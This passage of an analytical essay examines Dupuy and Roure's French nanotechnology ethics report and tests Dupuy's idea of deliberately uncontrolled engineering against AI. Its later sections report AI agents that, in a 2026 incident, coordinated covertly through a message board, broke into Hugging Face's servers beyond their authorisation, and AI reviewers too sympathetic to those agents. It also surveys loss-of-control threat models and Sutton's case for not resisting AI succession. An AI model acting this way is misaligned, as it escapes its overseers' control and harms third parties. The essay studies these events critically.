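Dupuy and Roure repeat Dupuy's strict definition of a risk, which requires a possible harm, some degree of likelihood, and a population whose welfare is used to measure the harm. Carbon nanotubes in a factory might meet all three conditions. Suppose 1,000 workers breathe them in and each has a 1 in 200 chance of developing lung disease. The state can then expect five cases and compare that harm with the cost of better ventilation.

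Most effects of a new technology fail the test, and the change of civilisation that the National Science Foundation promised fails on all three counts. The car had some effects that pass and some that fail. In 1900 an analyst might have tried to estimate how many people cars would kill. But cars also led to sprawling suburbs, and people still disagree about whether those are a harm.

Dupuy and Roure conclude that an ethical assessment must go far beyond risk analysis, and they repeat a warning from Britain's Environment Agency about the "tyranny" of such analysis. They also consider ordinary risks. Experts agreed at the time that nobody could predict the properties of manufactured nanoparticles, so toxicologists could not find every danger by measuring doses and their effects. Dupuy and Roure point out that the French state pays in the end when a major industrial risk comes true. Covering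 illness caused by asbestos, for example, was expected to cost a billion euros in 2005. The state therefore had a strong interest in setting limits early and settling who was responsible for what. This argument is the most practical in the report and does not depend on any view of life or mind.

### Five kinds of effect

Dupuy and Roure think most effects are not risks, so they sort the effects into five kinds. The first is effects on power, which they think explain most of the public's hostility. A handful of companies may gain control over how life is produced and reproduced. Science and technology may dominate the great majority of people, who have no scientific education. People become angry when they no longer control what they eat, and scientists feel humiliated when they have to do public relations to win "acceptability". Inequality between countries may grow. New techniques may also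 create new kinds of poverty by taking over things people used to do without them, as cities built around cars make life hard for anyone who has to walk.

The other four kinds of effect come from Dupuy's philosophy. They are effects on nature, once people see it as a machine with no boundary to transgress; on knowledge, once scientists know only what they have made; on ethics, because the machine view takes away the self that could choose; and on categories such as living and non-living.

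Several effects on power would pass the test for a risk after all. If a company patents a seed, economists can estimate how likely farmers are to lose income and how much. A better reason to consider power separately is that a total doesn't show who loses. If the company gains ten million euros and the farmers lose nine million, the total is positive, but the farmers are worse off.

Dupuy and Roure do little to address power in their thirteen recommendations, none of which is about patents or weapons. Yet they warn that unlimited patents in neuroscience might put useful treatments out of reach, and they predict an arms race in nano-weapons with practically no limits, in which deterrence would be impossible.

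### The thirteen recommendations

The two recommendations they considered most urgent were a permanent coordinator for all the ministries, attached to the prime minister, and a body accountable for carrying out the policy. The research ministry had taken the lead until then, but nanotechnology now also concerned industry, defence, justice and customs.

On safety, they wanted the state's regional industrial inspectors to monitor every site that handled nanoparticles. They also asked health and safety institutes to work on prevention, starting with product classifications and databases. On ethics, they asked the government to make sure the national ethics committee had the resources it needed, and to encourage the CNRS and the medical research agency INSERM to set up research centres on ethical and social implications. They supported a European observatory to track the social effects of the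 converging technologies.

Other recommendations simply promote the field. One is to create a research network linking the four NBIC fields, partly to help French teams compete for European funding. Another is to improve the image of nanotechnology in secondary schools, which is surprising from Dupuy, who had complained that year about scientists who talk like advertisers.

By their own account, Dupuy and Roure had already influenced policy. France's official position for a meeting of European ministers in September 2004 included their proposal for an observatory. When a new international standards committee seemed likely to have an American secretariat, they lobbied for the United States and Europe to share the secretariat, and the European standards group adopted that position at the last minute. Britain's standards body eventually got the role.

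### Ongoing normative assessment

In their sixth recommendation, Dupuy and Roure ask for the people and money to work out criteria for ongoing normative assessment. They call the method crucial and think lasting public trust probably depends on it. Dupuy and Grinbaum, who wanted something better than the precautionary principle, explain the method most fully in their paper.

A French law of 1995 defines the precautionary principle as the rule that a lack of scientific certainty must not delay effective and proportionate measures, at an acceptable cost, to prevent serious and irreversible damage to the environment. Dupuy and Grinbaum object that nobody can say what is proportionate to an unknown amount of damage. They also think the principle assumes that people know what they are uncertain about, when they may not even suspect the danger. For example, chemists developed the refrigerants known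 as CFCs around 1930 as a safe alternative to poisonous gases, and until 1974 nobody warned that they might destroy the ozone layer. France nevertheless wrote the precautionary principle into its constitution in March 2005.

Dupuy and Grinbaum describe their own method as a practice in which people assess technology and society together, because each changes the other. Those who do it range from a single scientist or research group to "the whole of the informed society", and they do it regularly as part of their usual work. They keep revising both their forecasts and the norms they use to judge what they foresee, and never reach a final verdict.

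The aim is for research and public discussion to produce an image of the future that is "sufficiently optimistic to be desirable" and credible enough to make people bring it about. They should also produce an image of a catastrophe that is repulsive and credible enough to make people prevent it. Dupuy and Grinbaum recognise that this is hard, because people do not believe a very hopeful image and a hopeless one paralyses them. A warning may also come too early for anyone to believe it or too late for anyone to act on it.

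The method relies on a circular view of time, which they call projected time. People act according to the future they expect, and their actions help determine that future. A forecaster must therefore publish a forecast that will still come true after people react to it. Suppose 10,000 drivers plan to use a road, and one of them stays at home for every two cars in the traffic forecast. If the forecast is 10,000 cars, only 5,000 will come, but if it is 6,667, the forecast will be right.

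Their reason for revising the norms as well comes from what philosophers call moral luck. Suppose a man drives home drunk and skids across a pedestrian crossing. If he kills a child, people judge him much more harshly than if the crossing had been empty, though he drove in exactly the same way. Dupuy and Grinbaum think society is like this driver, because later generations will judge its choices about technology by how they turn out. Even if they are right, this does not help anyone choose. The driver could have known before he set off that he should not drive.

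### Could anyone use it?

In their sixth recommendation, Dupuy and Roure admit that the method was not ready. They do not say who would call the assessors together, what evidence should change the assessors' minds, or whether the assessors could stop a project. They had just seen the European research programme require an ethics section in every nanotechnology proposal without setting out a procedure. By their account, neither the officials who designed the rule nor the applicants and evaluators were prepared for it.

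A committee could carry out a simple, worthwhile version of Dupuy's proposal without a new theory of time. Each year it could write down what it expected from carbon nanotubes, what finding would change its view and what limits it would then recommend, and compare these answers with the previous year's.

Another weakness, this time in the advice about catastrophes, is that no disaster could count against it. Dupuy and Grinbaum tell people to treat a catastrophe as inevitable, and say it will not happen if people apply the method correctly. They give the example of Sir John Stevens, the head of London's police, who said in March 2004 that some terrorist attack would inevitably get through but that his job was to make sure it did not. In July 2005, after he had retired, suicide bombers killed 52 people in London. A defender of the method could say that someone had applied it incorrectly, and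 could say the same after any disaster. Stevens's attitude may well have been right even so, and may have helped prevent other attacks.

The most serious problem is that an image of the future can meet both of Dupuy and Grinbaum's requirements and still be mere publicity. When President Clinton asked his audience to imagine the Library of Congress in a sugar cube, the image was attractive and people found it credible enough to fund. In her preface to Laurent's book, Bensaude-Vincent says that the road maps of Mihail Roco, who led the American initiative, impose a single direction of progress and avoid the alternatives. Dupuy would not want to endorse those road maps, but to reject them he needs a way to tell which futures are worth wanting, and the method leaves that judgment to the assessors.

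The Foresight Institute, which had promoted Drexler's ideas for years, was delighted with the paper. Its response, *Nanotechnology advice from philosopher & physicist surprisingly useful*, is signed by Christine, presumably Christine Peterson. She says she skipped to the conclusions because, as a practical person, she has limited time for philosophy. She found "excellent advice" there that closely matched what the institute was already doing. She welcomed the doubts about the precautionary principle and agreed that most people do not think of the future as real. She understood the advice well enough without the philosophy, but if Drexler's supporters could follow it without changing anything they did, it did little to restrain them.

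### Critic and promoter

Dupuy and Roure wanted to use ethics to build a lasting social consensus around nanotechnology. They suggested that a country that learns to anticipate what its citizens will tolerate may gain a competitive advantage. In the same report, they warned that viewing human beings as machines threatens the possibility of ethics. If they believed this, it is strange that they also recommended a network to promote the convergence of the four fields.

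The two positions are compatible if nanotechnology is inevitable, as Dupuy and Roure assumed, because a critic can then do more good by advising ministers than by refusing to. If it is not inevitable, Dupuy helped to promote something that he thought might leave people unable to govern themselves. He and Roure may also have wanted different things. Roure called for public investment to match the stakes in the title of an article on synthetic biology, listed on the contents page of Annales des Mines' *Réalités industrielles* (2010).

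In *Decentring Nanoethics toward Objects*, Bensaude-Vincent (2013) criticises the whole approach to ethics that grew up around nanotechnology. She grants that it encourages responsibility and prudence, but she thinks its focus on designers' responsibility revives the modern ideal of man as lord of nature and master of the future. She proposes that ethicists treat artefacts as individual things with a life of their own, rather than only as means to human ends or sources of profit.

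This criticism partly applies to Dupuy. He rejects the dream of mastering nature, but ongoing normative assessment is a plan for choosing a future and making it happen, which is a kind of mastery. But he would have good reason to resist her alternative, because someone has to be responsible for the harm a nanotube does, and the nanotube cannot be.

The practical side of her proposal is more persuasive. In *Le programme Nano2e*, Bensaude-Vincent, Guchet and colleagues (2010) set out to study particular objects, such as biochips, implants and drug carriers, by visiting the laboratories that make them. They refused to base their ethics only on future scenarios. They also observed that researchers ignore norms written by philosophers who do not know the work, because such norms do not seem to concern them. Dupuy's advice to ministers was open to that complaint. The Nano2e group had not solved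 the problem either, since its list of open questions includes whether philosophers should prescribe norms for nanotechnology at all.

Activists in Grenoble objected to official ethics of any kind. The city was about to get Minatec, a centre for micro- and nanotechnology that Dupuy and Roure expected to bring together 4,000 people. In *La part du feu*, the Grenoble collective Pièces et Main d'œuvre mocked the "pious" remarks about ethics and citizenship that seemed to end every press feature on nanotechnology. The collective's *La gigue des nanos* attacked a public official who had paid for Minatec first and called for debates and controls afterwards. It borrowed Dupuy's phrase, the "tsunami of nanotechnologies", and asked the official how anyone controls a tsunami.

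This is a good question, and it is awkward for Dupuy too. Promises to guide nanotechnology are empty if it is like a tsunami. But if people can guide it, then somebody chose to build Minatec, and the citizens of Grenoble could reasonably ask why nobody consulted them.

### The national ethics committee

Dupuy's influence is easiest to trace in the work of the national ethics committee, the CCNE. The committee set up a working group on nanotechnology in 2004, and Dupuy and Roure say they helped put the group in touch with researchers. The committee then heard evidence from four people, including Dupuy and Bensaude-Vincent. It issued its Opinion 96, *Ethical issues raised by nanosciences, nanotechnologies and health*, on 1 February 2007. The bibliography lists Dupuy and Roure's report, but this is weak evidence of his influence because it also lists a pamphlet from Grenoble about the "automation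 of human livestock".

A quotation in the text is better evidence. The committee distinguishes engineers who follow a precise plan from those who make molecular objects that can assemble themselves, copy themselves and evolve. In words the committee attributes to Dupuy, the second group wants "to create the unpredictable in the hope of controlling it when the time comes". This is much milder than non-mastery, because someone who hopes to control a thing later may be reckless but has not chosen to lose control of it.

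The committee accepted little else of what Dupuy said. It thought that biology, computing and cognitive science were already converging without nanotechnology, and gave the example of artificial arms that respond to an amputee's thoughts. It was suspicious of ethical norms set before the science is known, which is close to the opposite of Dupuy's advice. In its conclusion, it called the philosophical problem of man and machine important but said that the spread of nanoparticles without people's knowledge was "much more urgent".

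According to the committee, the world spent 10 billion dollars on nanotechnology research in 2005 and only 40 million, or 0.4 per cent, on studying possible side effects. It recommended better instruments for detecting nanoparticles, more research before products went on sale, clear labels for consumers, and a European rule requiring companies to register every new nanostructure. It also wanted doctoral students in the field to summarize the ethical issues in their theses. It did not mention ongoing normative assessment.

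### The debate that went behind closed doors

The government also organised a national public debate. According to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *La France va débattre des nanotechnologies*, the idea came from the health working group of the Grenelle de l'environnement, a large 2007 consultation on environmental policy. The group wanted the public to discuss how to control the risks of nanomaterials. The commission that runs such debates opened this one on 15 October 2009 and took it from city to city.

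Pièces et Main d'œuvre (2009) announced that they would boycott the Grenoble session on 1 December. They wrote that the organisers of sham consultations were following a France Telecom motto, "Faire participer, c'est faire accepter" (to get people to take part is to get them to accept). They believed that nobody could manage nanotechnology, genetically modified crops or nuclear power, so there was nothing to discuss about regulating nanotechnology.

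Laurent describes a meeting on nanotechnology in food that drew about two hundred people in Rennes on 7 January 2010. Someone in the audience declared that the only purpose of such meetings was to make people accept decisions. Others blew whistles, shouted slogans and unfurled a banner that read "Virtual debate, real nuisances". The organisers eventually moved the speakers to a closed room and broadcast the discussion on the internet. In *Révélations*, Pièces et Main d'œuvre called the whole series of meetings a promotional tour and reported that it would end in private on 23 February.

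The protesters were partly right about the timing, because parliament had made the compulsory declaration of nanomaterials a legal objective in August 2009, two months before the debate opened. But that decision was meant to monitor industry more closely, which hardly fits the claim that the state only wanted people to accept its products. The protesters also prevented other people from asking questions about their food. Dupuy and Roure had wanted public discussion to begin well before the markets grew, and by 2009 it was rather late for that.

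### The register

Parliament created the register, known as R-Nano, in July 2010. From January 2013, anyone in France who made, imported or distributed at least 100 grams of a nanomaterial in a year had to declare its identity, quantity and use. Much of the declared tonnage was carbon black and silica, which tyre makers had used for decades. Dupuy and Roure had recommended product databases, and the ethics committee had recommended compulsory registration, but the commitment came from the Grenelle laws, so the register can't simply be attributed to either recommendation.

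A yearly declaration is at least ongoing, but it is not normative, because nobody has to explain why a material is worth making. It has also been less informative than its supporters hoped. In 2020 ANSES, the health and safety agency that runs the register, found that many declarations were too incomplete or unreliable to use for assessing risks. In January that year, the European Union began to require specific information on nanomaterials under REACH, its general chemicals law. The requirement covers only companies that make or import at least a tonne of a substance a year, which is ten thousand times the French threshold.

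## Does the claim hold for artificial intelligence?

In his February 2004 article on nanotechnology, Dupuy named four computing fields where people already worked like his engineer of tomorrow: artificial life, genetic algorithms, robotics and distributed artificial intelligence, in which many programs work on a problem together. So AI was part of his case from the beginning, and it has changed far more since 2004 than nanotechnology has.

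Ray's self-copying programs and Thompson's evolved circuit come from two of these fields, and both men could switch off what they had made. Robotics was a mixed case. Most robots in 2004 were factory arms that repeated programmed movements, but Rodney Brooks of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had built small robots that reacted directly to their sensors without a central plan. In their 1989 paper "Fast, Cheap and Out of Control", he and Anita Flynn proposed sending large numbers of them to explore the solar system. "Out of control" meant that nobody on Earth would steer the robots, which is useful on Mars because a radio signal can take more than 20 minutes to arrive.

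### Grinbaum's move from nanotechnology to AI

Dupuy seems to have written little about AI since chatbots became popular. Grinbaum, his co-author in 2004, has applied their ideas to AI at CEA-Saclay, a French government research centre. *The Ethical Need for Watermarks in Machine-Generated Language* (2022), which Grinbaum wrote with Laurynas Adomaitis, cites his earlier essay "The nanotechnological golem". Jeremiah's golem warned that nobody would know who had made a stranger in the street. Grinbaum and Adomaitis similarly worry that readers cannot tell whether a person or a machine wrote a text, and they want developers to hide a detectable mark in what their machines write.

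In *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023) compared AI with experiments in which virologists altered a bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between mammals. American officials call such work "dual use research of concern", meaning that someone could directly use its results to cause serious harm. Grinbaum and Adomaitis put large language models, the programs behind chatbots, in the same category. They write that these models show "emergent behaviors without any obvious robust control mechanism" and that nobody designs them for a specific purpose. They say that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has admitted building a business around a technology not developed to solve any particular problem. This is close to Dupuy's picture of the engineer as an explorer.

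Grinbaum and Adomaitis found the same order of events in biology. When a team reconstructed the 1918 influenza virus in 2005, it added a statement about protecting public health only in a late revision of its paper, next to a remark about "historical curiosity". Grinbaum and Adomaitis think ethicists should pay attention to the desires and ambitions of such scientists as well as to risks and benefits. But they never say that anyone wants to lose control. They recommend standard tests, independent teams that try to make a model misbehave, and better training data, all of which would give developers more control.

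They also argue that makers should not be liable for everything their models may do, just as parents have only limited responsibility for their children. The comparison understates the makers' responsibility. Unlike parents, makers choose all the material their model learns from, sell copies of it to millions of customers, and can retrain it. The argument is also a poor defence for the engineer Dupuy describes, who builds something in order to be surprised by it and so could hardly plead that the result surprised him.

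Apart from these remarks, neither Dupuy nor Grinbaum has applied the 2004 argument to the way people now build AI, so what follows extends that argument and is not their own view.

### How training works

Nearly all recent AI consists of neural networks, which descend from the simplified neurons McCulloch and Pitts described in 1943. Each connection in a network has a weight, a number that multiplies the signal passing through it. Someone had to choose the wiring of the 1943 networks by hand. Engineers now choose an architecture (how many units there are and how they connect), a body of data and an objective, which is a formula that measures how wrong the network's output is. A computer then adjusts the weights to reduce the error.

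For example, a network might have a single weight, *w*, that multiplies its input. An engineer wants the input 2 to produce the output 6, and measures the error as (2*w* − 6)². If *w* starts at 1, the output is 2 and the error is 16. The slope of the error there is −16, so the error falls as *w* rises. If the computer subtracts a tenth of the current slope from *w* at each step, *w* goes to 2.6, then 2.92, then 2.984, and approaches 3.

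GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI announced in 2020, has 175 billion weights. OpenAI set them by training the model to predict the next fragment of a text, rather than by hand, and had to test the model to find out that it could add. After seeing a few examples, GPT-3 got about 80 per cent of three-digit sums right, while a version with 13 billion weights got fewer than one in ten.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two American writers who want governments to halt the development of superhuman AI, say in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that AIs are "grown, not crafted". They mean that engineers understand the process that adjusts the weights, but not how the resulting weights produce what the AI does. They agree with Dupuy that the engineer has to build first and find out afterwards, but disagree about what the engineer wants. In their account, he would gladly choose the AI's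 goals if he knew how.

In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) tested their forecast of human extinction against events between 2023 and 2025. Their description of training could be right even if the forecast is wrong.

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta who shared the 2024 Turing Award, explained why engineers should work this way in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". He recalled that researchers had spent decades building human knowledge into programs for chess, speech and vision, and that simpler methods with more computing power had overtaken them each time. He concluded that "the actual contents of minds are tremendously, irredeemably complex", so engineers should build in only the methods that let a machine find that complexity. Von Neumann had made much the same guess about visual analogy in 1948. Sutton's essay is better evidence for the first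 half of Dupuy's argument than anything Dupuy cited, because it comes from a leading engineer and describes what other engineers went on to do. But Sutton recommends the method because it performs better, not because nobody understands the result.

The success of training casts doubt on another of Dupuy's claims, that cognitive science leads the other fields. In the American report's verse, the cognitive scientists "can think it" and the others build it. Andler and Khamassi (2025) write in *IA, quo vadis ?* that neural networks began with a vague inspiration from biology, but that cognitive science and AI have since largely ignored each other. The developers of generative AI press ahead without looking to cognitive science for solutions to their difficulties.

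### A fixed objective and open abilities

Training is not self-organization of the kind Dupuy had in mind, because every change to a network's weights comes from a formula that engineers wrote. In this respect, training is less like a traffic jam, which forms without anyone setting a target, than like Arnold's directed evolution, where the experimenter decides what counts as better.

A language model's objective, however, is unusually open. It specifies how to score a prediction, but not what a network must be able to do to score well. A network that has to predict what follows "23 × 4 =" will do better if it can multiply, even though nobody set multiplication as a goal. Thompson knew his circuit's purpose, though not how it worked. GPT-3's developers had to discover much of what their model was for, so Dupuy's description of an engineer as an explorer fits them better than it fits Thompson.

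AI developers still want to predict what their models will be able to do. OpenAI predicted some of the results for GPT-4, released in 2023, from models trained with a thousandth of the computing power or less. Other abilities remained hard to predict. Some of the reported sudden jumps in ability may also come from how researchers scored the tests, as Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues at Stanford argued in 2023. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer and counts as correct only if every digit is right. A model that gets each digit right 60 per cent of the time will answer about 8 per cent of such sums correctly. At 90 per cent per digit, it will answer 59 per cent correctly. Steady improvement on each digit therefore looks like a sudden jump to someone who checks only whole answers.

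After the first stage of training, companies work hard to make a model's behaviour more predictable. People rate its answers, further training favours the answers they prefer, and testers try to provoke bad answers before release. A bank that uses a model to answer its customers does not want the model to quote interest rates that the bank has never offered, and a company selling to that bank regards such surprises as defects.

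Some researchers also try to recover the understanding that training leaves out. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small network added numbers on a clock with 113 hours, much as five hours after nine is two on an ordinary clock. The network represented numbers as positions on a circle and added them by rotation, a method that nobody had given it. So the simplest description of this network was much shorter than a list of its weights, contrary to the first step of Dupuy's argument. Researchers have explained only fragments of the largest models in this way, and von Neumann's guess may still be true of those models.

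### Hurricanes and proofs

Giuseppe Longo, an Italian mathematician at the École normale supérieure in Paris, thinks people mistake this sort of novelty for something greater. He argues this in *La créativité du vivant face à l'émergence des corrélations*, a chapter in a collective volume that the French graduate school EUR ArTeC published in December 2025.

A language model gives each possible next word a probability. Longo points out that if a program always took the most probable word, the same question would get the same answer every time. Developers therefore add chance. In one common method, the program keeps just enough of the most probable words for their probabilities to add up to a chosen total, then picks one of them at random. Suppose that after "Marie's favourite dish is" a model gives "pizza" a probability of 50 per cent, "pasta" 30, "soup" 15 and all other words, including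 "wood", 5 between them. If the total is set at 90 per cent, the program will choose among "pizza", "pasta" and "soup", and never "wood".

Longo says that developers introduced chance explicitly to make people believe that the machine is creative. If so, engineers are deliberately producing surprise, which seems to support Dupuy. But developers also had an ordinary reason to introduce chance, since text made only of the most probable words tends to become dull and repetitive. They can also control how much surprise they want, or turn it off.

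Longo argues more broadly that emergence is not creativity. A hurricane takes a new and unpredictable shape each time, but nobody calls it creative. He thinks the patterns in a language model's output emerge in the same way, through the mathematics of large networks, and make sense only because people wrote the sentences the model depends on. Living things produce novelty through a history in which their bodies act and take risks. His example is a jazz singer who dares to change a few notes of a standard in front of an audience.

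If he is right, Dupuy's fourth step does not apply to language models, because their makers have not reproduced life's capacity to create something radically new. But this is little reassurance that people can control the models, since people cannot stop a hurricane, whether or not it is creative.

Longo's account of what machines cannot do also quickly became outdated. He wrote that every new mathematical proof requires new concepts, and he cited work suggesting that language models could not produce proofs by contradiction, in which one assumes the opposite of a claim and derives an absurdity. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about waves that had been open since 1991. Either a new proof does not always require new concepts or a machine can supply them. Longo could still argue that the proof means nothing to the machine, but the mathematicians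 who read it learned something no person had worked out.

### Researchers who reward novelty

Dupuy's claim that engineers judge success by surprise is literally true of one line of AI research. In experiments published in 2011, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, then at the University of Central Florida, evolved neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a hard maze. When they scored robots by how close they got to the exit, they found a solution in only 3 of 40 attempts, because this score led robots into dead ends near the exit. When they ignored the exit and kept the robots that ended up where no earlier robot had been, they found a solution in 39 of 40 attempts.

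In 2024 Edward Hughes and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued that AI will need a similar property, which they called open-endedness, to surpass people in general ability. They defined an open-ended system as one that keeps producing things an observer cannot predict from what he knows so far. These things must also be learnable, so that studying them helps him predict later ones. Random static on a television screen is not learnable, because studying it doesn't help anyone predict what comes next.

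This is the closest that researchers at a leading AI company have come to Dupuy's engineer, and their definition of the goal includes surprise. But they also require that the surprise can lead to understanding, whereas Dupuy's engineer is supposed to seek non-mastery as an end in itself. The definition does not call for a system that people cannot stop. Lehman and Stanley's robots existed only in simulation, and they still had to get out of the maze for a run to count as a solution.

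### The agents that were supposed to work alone

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking skills broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps without a person approving each one. Ryan Greenblatt, Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk investigated the incident for METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, and published their findings in August.

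Grinbaum (2026), in *The Hermon Moment*, uses an idea of Dupuy's to interpret these findings. OpenAI had meant the agents to work independently, but about 1,200 of them found a place to leave one another messages and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 then took part in the attack. They developed conventions for claiming a task or calling a halt, and some began coordinating others. Some risked ending their own runs to obtain information the rest could use, and one of these wrote in its reasoning, "We should obey collective".

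Grinbaum takes from Dupuy's *La marque du sacré* (2010) the idea of self-transcendence, in which individuals together produce an order that then seems to them to come from above. For example, people form a queue by standing in it, but each newcomer finds it already in place and goes to the back. Grinbaum thinks that the agents' message board became an authority in this sense, because later agents treated its conventions as reasons for what they did. He does not conclude that the board was a person or that its authority was legitimate, and he warns that an agent's written reasoning may not reveal the causes of its behaviour.

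In 2026 many AI systems organized themselves, in one of the fields that Dupuy had listed in 2004. The agents had learned words such as "veto" and "commitment" from human writing, so this organization was not entirely their own invention. But nobody had imposed it on them, and it helped them do something their makers had not authorised. Dupuy was right that the interaction of many parts can produce behaviour that the people responsible for them do not control.

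Dupuy was wrong about their purpose, at least in this case. Grinbaum stresses that nobody deliberately created the collective. If OpenAI had wanted to see what a thousand agents would do together, it would have let them talk to each other from the start. Grinbaum explains the incident through self-transcendence rather than non-mastery. Self-transcendence works better here because it explains how control can be lost without assuming that anybody wanted to lose it.

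Grinbaum's title refers to a Jewish legend in which two hundred angels swear an oath on Mount Hermon to commit a sin together, so that their leader will not be punished alone. He found no such founding moment among the agents. He expects people to invent one, because a story with a beginning and a main character is easier to understand than 70,000 messages. Within days, reporters were writing of a "swarm" and a "hive mind". He warns that people may blame the collective and look less closely at those who designed, deployed and supervised the agents.

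This is stricter than the comparison with parents he made three years earlier. Grinbaum now thinks that before developers run another such experiment, they should explain to everyone it might harm what conditions would justify it. He also repeats the argument about moral luck from his work with Dupuy, that the public will judge the experimenters partly by consequences they could not control. That is true, but OpenAI could have checked beforehand whether the agents could reach one another.

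### Four explanations

Dupuy says that engineers will take such risks by design. Other people explain the same behaviour by competition, by negligence or by an open wish to see AI succeed humanity. These explanations are easier to tell apart if one imagines making AI developers two offers:

| Why developers take the risk | A free and reliable off switch | A binding agreement that all their rivals will stop |
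|---|---|---|
| Design: they want creations that escape them | Refuse | Refuse |
| Competition: they fear that someone else will get there first | Accept | Accept |
| Negligence: they have not looked hard enough at the danger | Accept, once someone points out the need | See little reason for it |
| Welcome: they think AI should take over from people | Refuse, at least in the end | Refuse |

Nobody can make either offer yet, but what developers have said and done gives some idea of how they would answer.

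The best argument for Dupuy's claim starts from what AI companies are trying to build. Andler and Khamassi write that general artificial intelligence requires some autonomy, by which they mean a system's capacity to set its own goals. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines its aim as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Someone who sets out to build a system that chooses its own goals seems to give up some control on purpose.

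How much control he gives up depends on the goals. A shop manager sets the week's goals and decides how to meet them, but the owner can still overrule or dismiss her. A company that wants an AI to run a shop wants the same arrangement and would accept an off switch.

Some people might go further and give up control deliberately. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) collects a definition in which loss of control "can happen intentionally or not", typically when a system is given or develops a strong goal of self-preservation. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) likewise lists an individual who deliberately unleashes a powerful system. But that person may be a terrorist who knows exactly what he wants, and one such person would not show that engineers in general seek to be surprised.

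Sutton is the best-known scientist who welcomes the prospect of AI successors. In a 2023 lecture in Shanghai, he urged people to prepare for succession and not to resist it. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that no single authority speaks for humanity, that researchers will find out how intelligence works, that they will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain power over time. He concluded that succession to AI or enhanced humans is inevitable, and suggested that people could think of these successors as their children.

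He would probably refuse both offers, but not for Dupuy's reasons. In the same interview he said that people and animals reproduce without understanding how they work, and that AI begins an age of designed minds, which their makers will understand. So he welcomes the loss of human control while expecting more mastery in the sense of understanding. He also doubts that language models are the way to get there, so his reasons for welcoming AI successors don't explain why the largest companies are building language models.

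**Negligence** best fits the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI meant to isolate its agents and failed. In November 2026 California sued the company, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. A lawsuit is only an accusation, though, and a safeguard can fail even if its builders were careful. Negligence also becomes a worse explanation with each failure, because a company that repeats the experiment with the same precautions can no longer say it overlooked the danger.

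Axios reported in November 2026 that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, another leading AI company, no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had found these models hard to contain or control in tests. Some employees thought the problem could be solved, while others wanted training to stop. Since these people have noticed the danger, negligence does not explain why their companies carry on. Design does not explain it either, because engineers who measured their success by how far their creation escaped them would have welcomed the test results, and these employees were worried by them.

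The remaining explanation, and the one most people in the industry give, is competition. In early 2023 Elon Musk signed an open letter calling for a pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4, and by that summer he had announced his own AI company. Although these actions seem inconsistent, one would expect both from someone who would accept an agreement binding everyone but did not get one.

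People can also lose control gradually through competition, without any AI escaping or anyone intending harm. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes firms and armies that hand over decisions to AI because others have done so, until they need still more AI to keep up. Each decision is sensible by itself, but switching the systems off becomes steadily harder. For example, a hospital that lets AI draw up its staff rota saves money in the first year. After ten years, it can still switch the system off, but nobody there remembers how to draw up a rota by hand.

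Something similar may be happening in AI research. In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People supervised the work, and the estimate relied on ratings by the company's own models. The obvious reason for delegating so much in six months is speed, and by publishing the figure Anthropic is at least trying to keep track of what it has handed over. Both points count against treating the deliberate handover as support for Dupuy. *Superintelligence Strategy* names automated research that advances faster than its safeguards as one of the main ways people could lose control.

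Official scientific assessments are more cautious about where this leads. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) said that the likelihood of extreme failures of control was "highly contentious" among experts, and that the systems of that time did not show the behaviour in question. It added that permanently losing control need not be a catastrophe, since computer viruses have spread almost irreversibly without bringing down the internet. The first full edition, published in January 2025 as the *International AI Safety Report*, still treated loss of control as hypothetical, but noted that competition can lead companies or countries to accept greater risks to stay ahead. The agents of July 2026 have made the subject less hypothetical by acting outside their makers' control for a time, though nothing about the episode was irreversible.

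Competition does not explain everything either. Both companies told Axios that safety might slow them down, and a company that cared only about winning would not withhold its best models for long. Some developers also believe they can solve the problems in time, and may be mistaken.

Dupuy had mentioned competition in 2004, when he listed the forces behind nanotechnology on the page before he announced non-mastery: scientists excited by possible breakthroughs, industrialists hoping for enormous markets, and governments terrified of losing an industrial, economic and military race. He added *la fuite en avant technologique*, a headlong flight forward in which only technology seems able to contain the unwanted effects of technology. For AI, this list is a better guide than the theory that follows it. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the break-in at Hugging Face, they had the messages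 and about 1,300 long transcripts to read, far more than people could get through. They gave much of the work to AI systems, and Grinbaum reports that some of these were too sympathetic to the agents they were examining.
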